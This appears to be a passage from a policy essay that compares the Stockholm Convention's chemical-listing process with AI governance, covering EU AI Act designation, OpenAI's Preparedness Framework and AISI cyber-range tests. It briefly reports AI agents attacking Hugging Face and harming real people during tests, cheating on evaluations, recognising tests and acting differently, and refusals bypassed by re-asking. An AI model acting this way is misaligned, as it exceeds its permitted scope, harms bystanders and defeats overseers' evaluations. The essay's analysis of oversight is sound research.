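The panel's alert is weaker than the Stockholm committee's recommendation. The Commission does not have to investigate after an alert, and it must inform the board that represents the member states before it does. The panel also cannot stop a designation, because the Commission can act without it. By contrast, governments cannot normally list a chemical under the Stockholm Convention until the committee has reviewed it.

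On the other hand, the panel's members do not owe their seats to particular governments, so they have less reason to defend a national industry. Their independence from the Commission is harder to judge, because the Commission chooses them and decides whether to act on their advice.

A company whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment six months after the decision, if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the company can try again six months later. Chemical companies have no such right under the Stockholm Convention.

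### Has the Commission designated any models?

There seems to be no public record of a designation or a qualified alert as of late November 2026. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but no list seems to have appeared.

One likely reason is that the Commission has had little need to designate models. The leading companies' largest models probably all exceed 10^25 operations, so they fall into the class without being designated. The procedure is also new. The panel had held only its first meeting by the start of August 2026, and the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* gives 23 November as the date of the next.

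The Commission has been more active with models already in the class. Companies had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until a year later. During that year, it held "technical compliance dialogues" with them (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It can now demand information and access to a model for testing, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market.

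The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act on 29 August 2026, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. One set, about safety, security and independent testing, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

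Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this transition period can cover versions of them released much later.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

Developers update their models constantly, so the EU faces a problem similar to the one chemical families pose for the Stockholm Convention. The Commission treats all versions that one company builds from the same large pre-training run as one model. Pre-training is the first and usually the most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. A company therefore cannot avoid its duties by releasing the same model under a new name.

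The same definition extends the transition period. If a company put a model on the market in June 2025 and released an improved version in June 2026, the newer version may count as the old model and have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders often can't tell from a product's name whether this applies, because they don't know which pre-training run it comes from.

The Commission regards a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough guide is that the modification must use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the modification would need more than 2 × 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is in the systemic-risk class, the guide is a third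 of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

These figures are a poor guide to some dangerous changes. Removing a model's safeguards by training it on a few thousand examples takes a tiny fraction of the original computation. The general test of a significant change in systemic risk might cover that case, but the numerical guide would not. The chlorine limit for medium-chain paraffins has the same weakness.

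### Changing the EU's numbers

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is a rule it makes under powers the legislators have given it. *Article 97 exercise of the delegation* gives the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The Commission can amend the criteria in Annex XIII in the same way.

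The Council can object to a change only by qualified majority, so no single country can block one, and none can opt out. The Stockholm parties, by contrast, can change the criteria in Annex D only by consensus. The EU can be much faster because its members have already agreed to give the Commission the power to make such changes, and because its courts can enforce them.

The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient, but these developments can call for opposite changes. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^24 in 2026. The threshold would have to fall by three-quarters to keep covering models with that capability. Cheaper hardware, however, is a reason to raise the threshold, because it allows more companies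 to train models above it, including many that are no longer among the most advanced. The power to designate individual models matters because a single threshold cannot be lowered and raised at the same time.

In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, but the threshold is still 10^25.

### How OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track

The EU classifies whole models, while several companies classify particular capabilities. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and substantially revised it in April 2025. The revised version has five criteria for deciding whether to track a capability.

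| Criterion | What it means |
|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to lead to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests exist, or OpenAI can create them, that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm could include thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | People could not already cause the harm on that scale, or at that cost, without advanced AI |
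| Instantaneous or irremediable | People would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly reverse it |

Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracked capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it.

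Some of OpenAI's criteria resemble those for chemicals. The criterion of irremediable harm reflects much the same concern as the persistence of a POP, which is hard to remove once it has spread. The requirement that a risk be measurable is more questionable. When laboratory tests failed to show that PFOS accumulated in animals, the Stockholm committee could rely on other evidence. OpenAI's criteria have no such alternative, so a dangerous capability might go untracked because nobody has a good test for it. The framework partly deals with this through a second group of "research" categories, such as sandbagging (when a model deliberately does badly on a test), which OpenAI studies without setting the same formal levels.

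OpenAI can also drop a capability from its framework, as it did with persuasion, which it tracked in the 2023 version but not in the 2025 version. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through other policies. The EU still includes harmful manipulation among its systemic risks, so a model could need a manipulation assessment under EU law but not under its developer's own framework.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The framework binds only OpenAI, which can rewrite it at any time. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during a test.

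### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI first applied the Critical level to GPT-6 Astra, its leading model in September 2026. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework also called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

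On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. It formally placed Astra at that level on 1 September, in its post *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

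OpenAI went from its first public warning to a decision in 25 days, while a chemical typically takes about four years to go from nomination to listing. OpenAI also acted before it was certain, which is close to the broader reading of the Stockholm treaty's precaution clause. A company can move this quickly because it has the model, runs the tests and needs nobody else's agreement.

But the company that decides how dangerous a product is also earns money from selling it. In Astra's case OpenAI chose the stricter classification, which suggests that the framework has some effect on its decisions. It also chose the safeguards and judged them good enough for a release two days later. No outside body had to agree to either decision, and neither would have bound a competitor with an equally capable model.

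### Proposals for international agreements

The most detailed proposal for a treaty with adjustable limits is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people.

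The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would check compliance mainly by tracking the specialised chips that AI training requires. A technical body would revise the thresholds and definitions as training methods changed.

This would give experts more power than they have under the Stockholm Convention, where they recommend and governments decide. The case for it is that a fixed limit would fail quickly. If better algorithms let a developer build a forbidden system with 5 × 10^23 operations, the ban would not cover it, and a change made at the next conference two years later could come too late. The case against it is that a lower limit could make a country's existing projects illegal without its agreement. The EU's threshold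 has milder consequences, because a model that crosses it stays on the market.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each country regulate its own companies and that an International AI Organization certify whether the country's regulation meets agreed standards. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI from countries without a certificate. A government would be free to stay out, but its exporters would suffer. The Stockholm Convention applies milder pressure by restricting trade in listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

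In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI with 40 members. The panel summarises research for governments but cannot classify a model or propose a limit.

The next table compares the main arrangements with a Stockholm listing.

| Arrangement | Who may propose a change | Test | Who decides | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm listing | Any party | Annexes D, E and F | The COP, on the committee's advice | Parties that have not opted out; opt-in countries only if they ratify |
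| EU compute threshold | The Commission | Whether the number still reflects the state of the art | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU |
| EU designation of one model | The Commission or its scientific panel | Annex XIII | The Commission | The model's provider |
| OpenAI's tracked capabilities | OpenAI's staff | The five criteria | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI |
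| MIRI's draft agreement | The technical body | Whether the limits still prevent dangerous training | The technical body | Countries that join |

### The Stockholm Convention as a model for AI

No published proposal for an AI agreement seems to use the Stockholm Convention's listing procedure as its model or examine in detail how the procedure would work for AI.

Authors looking for precedents have mostly turned to arms control. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five cases: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties on nuclear weapons, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of sensitive technology, and the Biological Weapons Convention. These cases make sense if the main worry is cheating, because arms control treaties have had to deal with governments that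 hide what they are doing. The Stockholm Convention is more relevant to deciding what an agreement should cover when the list has to keep growing and the evidence is incomplete, though it has little to offer on inspections.

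## Applying the procedure to AI

An AI version of the Stockholm procedure would need its own screening criteria. No government or institute seems to have written any, so the criteria, worked case and treaty designs below are a thought experiment. Governments would list capabilities, such as autonomous cyber attack, and developers whose models have a listed capability would take on duties. A list of individual models would go out of date as quickly as a list of single molecules, because developers replace their models within months.

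### A counterpart for each criterion

Three of the four criteria in Annex D have a rough counterpart.

| Annex D criterion | AI counterpart | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Nobody can recall the capability | Models that anyone can download have it, or will probably have it within a year |
| Long-range transport | The capability spreads across borders | People in one country can use it to harm people in another |
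| Adverse effects | Uplift: attackers can do more with the model than without it | Trials with human attackers, or tests in which the model completes an attack alone |
| Bioaccumulation | None | – |

A persistent chemical remains in the environment after people stop releasing it. Similarly, an open-weight model, whose weights (the parameters set by training) anyone can download, remains available after its developer stops distributing it. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, often before their release, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose these options when they publish the weights, because people can then remove the safeguards and run copies on private computers.

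But a model's persistence depends on a decision to publish its weights, whereas a chemical's half-life is a property of the molecule. The same model would therefore fail the persistence test the day before its release and pass it the day after. The harm may also fade while copies remain. A model from 2026 will still run in 2036, but by then defenders may have fixed most of the flaws it can exploit.

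Asking whether a capability can be withdrawn works better than asking whether a particular model can. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models did about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Within a year, it may therefore be impossible to withdraw a capability that only closed models have today.

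The criterion for transport has the opposite problem, because almost everything would meet it. Anyone can copy published weights to another country within hours, and people worldwide use closed models through a website. A test of whether the capability can harm people in another country would be a little more selective. Cyber attack would meet that test. A model that helps landlords reject tenants may do serious harm, but most of it stays in one country, where national law can deal with it.

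Uplift is the closest match to toxicity. Suppose 100 inexperienced attackers try to break into a test network with ordinary tools, and 5 succeed. If 25 of another 100 succeed with the help of a model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Unlike toxicity, this figure depends on what other tools attackers have. If each new model adds only a little to what attackers could do with the previous one, every model can pass as harmless while the total danger grows large. A committee could avoid this by measuring every model against the same set of tools, such as those available in 2024.

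The bioaccumulation criterion has no counterpart in AI, because nothing about AI builds up in the people it harms as a POP builds up in a predator. Models trained on the output of other models do pick up some of their abilities, but those abilities build up in the models, not in people. This gap matters because the bioaccumulation criterion excludes many chemicals that would meet the other criteria. Since the transport criterion would exclude so little, an AI list would depend on persistence and harm alone.

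One could fill the gap by testing how cheaply a user can repeat an attack, since repetition also makes a small cause add up to a large effect. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. But prices depend on the market and can change in a week, so this would be a new criterion rather than a translation of the old one.

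### Screening autonomous cyber attack

Suppose that in spring 2026 a government had nominated autonomous cyber attack, defined as the ability to take control of an organisation's computer network without human help. A year earlier, the committee would have had little to review. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level security task before April 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time.

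Those tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI added results for open-weight models in July.

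| Model | Published | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Unfinished, 16 steps on average | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Unfinished |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Unfinished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | July 2026 | Unfinished | – |

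By May, the evidence would have met the criterion for adverse effects, because screening requires only a potential for damage. The evidence showed no more than that potential, since the ranges had no active defenders or defensive software and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Persistence would have been harder to show. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested, stalled partway through The Last Ones. Adding four to seven months to April 2026 suggests that open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November, but AISI warned that they might not repeat the latest jump. The committee would have had to reject the nomination if the criterion required an existing open-weight model with the capability, but could have accepted it in July if a well-founded forecast was enough. Allowing a forecast seems the better rule, since it can be checked in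 the later stages.

### The risk profile

For the risk profile, the committee would have to decide whether the spread of the capability was likely to cause harm significant enough to warrant global action. Attacks on undefended networks are weak evidence of that. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, provides better evidence, since Zero Energy is a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

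The models started without login details and had to obtain an encoded form of the main administrator's password for the research part of the network. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

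Several features made the test easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one Windows protection, and that no security team was watching the network. A faulty router setting also let the models reach internal systems without breaking through the outer ones. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI described this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise".

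AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. A larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. The earlier description of the network's difficulty can also be true, because "a floor" refers to how fully AISI tested the models' abilities.

How much harm follows is less certain. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British business networks on their own, but said the test did not prove that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but not how much the AI contributed.

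Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records the sceptics' reasonable point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not cause a catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so its developer can block users and watch for misuse. Its launch is much weaker evidence about an open-weight model with the same ability, and a risk profile would have to consider open-weight models because nobody can recall them.

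AISI did not measure uplift to human attackers, which is the most important missing evidence. In December 2026 the committee would have had strong evidence of the capability and weaker evidence of the harm, much as it did with the brominated dioxins. A sceptical member could fairly ask for a trial with human attackers first. But Haigh expected open-weight models comparable to the Astra models during 2027, so if the committee waited a year, it might be assessing a capability that could no longer be withdrawn. The precaution clause was written for this kind of choice, and adopting the risk profile would be defensible.

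### The control evaluation

A complete ban would deprive defenders as well as attackers. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from July 2026, describes how the institute's engineers used advanced models to look for security mistakes in their own cloud systems. Defenders need almost all the same skills as attackers, because they have to find a weakness before they can fix it.

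A ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models would be narrower, but it would still lose some of the benefits that AISI lists for open-weight models. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own needs and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

Developers might instead publish the weights with safeguards built in, but the evidence is discouraging. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a cyber task, AISI could usually get it to comply just by asking again. Removing dangerous material from the training data may work better. In October 2026 AISI found this effective for open-weight models that work with proteins, though further training might undo it. It is doubtful that this would work for hacking, which draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

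Better cyber defences would be the counterpart of a safer substitute chemical. The National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to fix flaws within hours, remove unnecessary connections to the internet and replace systems they cannot monitor. These measures help whatever model an attacker uses, but a small hospital or a poor country may not be able to afford them.

By December 2026 the committee could have compared these options in outline, but without good estimates of their costs in different countries. The available evidence supports a restriction like those in Annex B rather than a ban. The restriction would let developers build such models but require them to keep the weights closed and give full access only to vetted security teams.

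### Can a review keep up?

A chemical typically takes four years to go from nomination to listing. AISI tracks AI progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured as the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. For software tasks in general, AISI used data from METR, a research non-profit, to calculate a doubling time of about four months.

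At that rate, twelve doublings in four years give about 4,000-fold growth (2^12). The next table applies the three rates to a model that can complete 16-minute tasks, which is AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at an 80% success rate.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 48 months | Growth | Task length after 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 | 64-fold | 17 hours |
| 4.7 months | 10.2 | About 1,200-fold | About 320 hours, or 8 working weeks |
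| 4 months | 12 | About 4,100-fold | About 1,090 hours, or 27 working weeks |

These figures are not forecasts. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, only six take 8 hours or more, and AISI does not treat the trend as a law. But even at the slowest rate, the length of task AI can complete would grow from 15 minutes to two working days during a single review. The fastest possible Stockholm review takes two years and ten months, which would still allow about 360-fold growth if task length doubled every four months.

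Part of the review would still hold after four years. A finding that a model can take over a network would remain true even if later models could do it faster. The assessment of controls would become less reliable, because safeguards that stop a 2026 model may not stop a 2030 model. Attackers could also use the capability for most of those four years.

Provisional listing would help with that. Light duties, such as sharing test results and not releasing the model's weights, could start as soon as a capability passed screening and lapse after a year if the committee had not adopted a risk profile. Lenient screening would then do more harm than it does for chemicals, because each capability passed by mistake would hold up harmless models. The duties would therefore have to stay light.

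A standing committee would save more time. If full-time experts spent three months on each of the three stages and governments voted three months later, the procedure would take a year. At a four-month doubling time, task length would grow 8-fold in that year, instead of 4,000-fold over four years. Countries with few specialists would struggle to keep up, and the treaty would probably have to fund their staff.

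Listing by class would avoid a new review for each model. If the class included every model that can take over a network like Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra would have entered it without a nomination, and so would its successors. Someone would still have to test each model and designate it as a member of the class. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. A test can still show which models belong to the class even if all the leading models pass it and it no longer shows which is the most capable.

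### Scores that move

A chemical's half-life varies with temperature, but chemists can fix the temperature and get roughly the same answer each time. A model's score depends much more on how the evaluators run the test. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Without this cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length for them.

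The score also depends on the model's version and on the software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. Two sets of results for Mythos Preview suggest that the version matters, although the difference between 3 and 6 successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones could be chance. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

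These problems mostly weaken the evidence from failures, since a model may have had too few tokens or poor tools, or may have held back. A success is better evidence, provided that someone checks the record of the attempt to confirm that the model did not cheat or benefit from a faulty router. A committee could therefore accept one verified success as enough for screening and give little weight to failures. PFOS is a fair precedent because it fell below the bioaccumulation threshold in fish but accumulated in polar bears.

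OpenAI has proposed a measure that might avoid some of this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor AI better, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Pachocki gave no figure or date for the first limit.

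Perplexity is also hard to compare between models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per token. If two models predict a 1,000-word text with the same total error of 1,000 on the logarithmic scale, but one splits it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their errors per token are 0.80 and 0.63.

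That difference is about twice the gap between GPT-3.5 (0.99) and GPT-4 (0.91) reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026). Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. Perplexity would still measure general ability rather than the danger of any particular use, so it could replace a compute threshold more easily than a risk profile.

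### Evidence in the developers' hands

Any laboratory can buy a chemical and test it, but outsiders can test a closed model only on the developer's terms. They also need the developer to switch off the model's safeguards to find out what it could do without them. AISI had this kind of access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy but has published results only for OpenAI's.

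Independent experts can test open-weight models most freely, but their tests come too late to prevent the release, and nobody can recall the models afterwards.

A treaty could make access a condition of selling a model in member countries, and the committee could presume that a capability exists if a developer refuses to allow tests. Such a presumption would be harsher than anything in the Stockholm Convention, but the developer could rebut it at any time by allowing the tests. Governments may be a bigger obstacle than developers. China is very unlikely to give its best closed model to a British laboratory, and the United States is very unlikely to give one to a Chinese laboratory. Each country could instead let an approved team test the model on its own premises, which would protect the weights but require other countries to trust the results.

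Testing can also stop. During one of AISI's evaluations, AI agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August 2026, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A treaty that relied only on AISI would have had no new evidence on the most dangerous capabilities for weeks. A treaty would therefore need several laboratories, preferably in countries that do not fully trust one another.

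### When one country stays out

When a country opts out of a chemical listing, the damage is roughly proportional to its share of production. If it makes a tenth of the world's supply, the other countries can still eliminate up to nine-tenths. But if one developer in one country publishes a model's weights, it can give the capability to everyone, including people in all the countries that accepted the listing.

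This makes universal acceptance more important and less likely. Suppose five countries have developers able to publish such a model, and each country has a 10% chance of opting out. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one opts out is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

Opt-outs are a smaller problem for closed models. If a country requires its developers to vet their users, attackers lose access to those developers' models even if another country has no such rule, though they may switch to a weaker or more expensive model. Opt-outs are therefore most damaging to controls on publishing weights.

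Member countries could also put pressure on non-members. The Stockholm treaty limits exports of listed chemicals to non-parties, and an AI treaty could do the same with advanced chips and rented computing power. This would work best against countries that cannot make their own chips. It would have little effect on the United States, and its effect on China would shrink as China's chip industry grows.

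### Defence uses

Armed forces want many of the capabilities that a treaty would list, such as breaking into an enemy's network. They already use general-purpose AI. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used tools such as Anthropic's Claude in the war against Iran. A blanket exemption for defence would leave some of the most capable users outside the rules.

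The Stockholm system allows specific exemptions for named uses, with expiry dates, which is better than having to choose between a full ban and no ban. It also closes exemptions that nobody uses. By 2015, for example, no party was registered to use PFOS in carpets, clothing or packaging, so no party could register for those uses again, according to a decision that the UK government (2024) reproduces.

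Governments will not list secret weapons in a public register, but they might declare that they have a military exemption without describing the system. The exemption could require them to keep the model's weights on secure government computers. Other countries could not easily verify this, and it would not limit what an army does with the model. It would still allow military use without allowing publication, after which a capability cannot be recalled.

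### What is worth copying

The strongest reason to agree on criteria before considering cases is that every AI case has an obvious target. If governments had begun discussing autonomous cyber attack in December 2026, the rules would have looked like rules against OpenAI. Criteria written earlier would at least have applied to whichever company came first. Pachocki's proposal has the same merit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI followed the proposal on 30 November by calling for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems.

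The criteria should be easier to change than Annex D, which the parties can amend only by consensus. A treaty could fix the kinds of evidence, such as uplift and recall, and let governments update the tests and cut-offs by vote. Otherwise, a committee in 2030 might still have to test models on a cyber range that every model solved in 2026.

Judging hazard before cost would be at least as useful for AI as for chemicals, because the models that can break into networks are also their developers' most valuable products. A finding of hazard would remain valid even if governments then exempted defence uses.

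Published reasons matter more when outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The committee would have to withhold details that could help an attacker, but it could still publish the success rate, the test conditions, the known faults and any dissenting opinions. AISI's results for Zero Energy show that this is possible. AISI reported both that the models won every completed run and that the router was faulty, so readers can judge how much the fault matters.

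The Stockholm Convention allows appeals only against a refusal. This would no longer be fair if provisional duties applied to AI models from screening onwards, so a developer should also be able to challenge the designation of its model, as it can in the EU. The duties should stay in force until the appeal is decided.

### A design with opt-outs and one without

Both designs compared here would have a standing committee, list items by class, and require a three-quarters vote of governments. They differ in what happens to a government that loses the vote.

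| | Opt-outs allowed | No opt-outs |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Every member that has not refused within 90 days | Every member |
| What a dissenting government can do | Refuse one listing and accept the rest | Comply, or leave the treaty |
| Likely membership | Broad | Narrower, perhaps without the leading AI powers |
| Main weakness | A single refusal can undo a ban on publishing weights | Governments may not join, or may agree only to weak listings |

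A treaty without opt-outs looks better suited to a capability that one country can release to all the others. It would work if the United States, China and the few other countries with leading developers joined and stayed. But a government that would have opted out of one listing might refuse the whole treaty, and the other countries would also lose its cooperation on testing and safeguards.

In November 2026, 128 states met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, and nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Because the talks require consensus, the states agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028, which may not be binding. A three-quarters vote would prevent that kind of veto, but governments that refuse to bind themselves on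 weapons are unlikely to let a majority bind them on AI.

Allowing opt-outs is therefore more realistic for most duties, such as sharing test results, vetting users and maintaining safeguards. Each country that accepts these duties reduces the risk somewhat, even if others refuse.

A ban on publishing weights needs an extra condition, that it takes effect only when every country with a developer at the listed level has accepted it. No government would then be bound against its will, and none would have to hold back its own developers while a rival published an equivalent model. The condition would let any of those countries block the ban, but even without the condition, any of them could defeat the ban by staying out. Until all of them accepted, only the provisional duties would apply, and open-weight models might well reach the listed level in the meantime.
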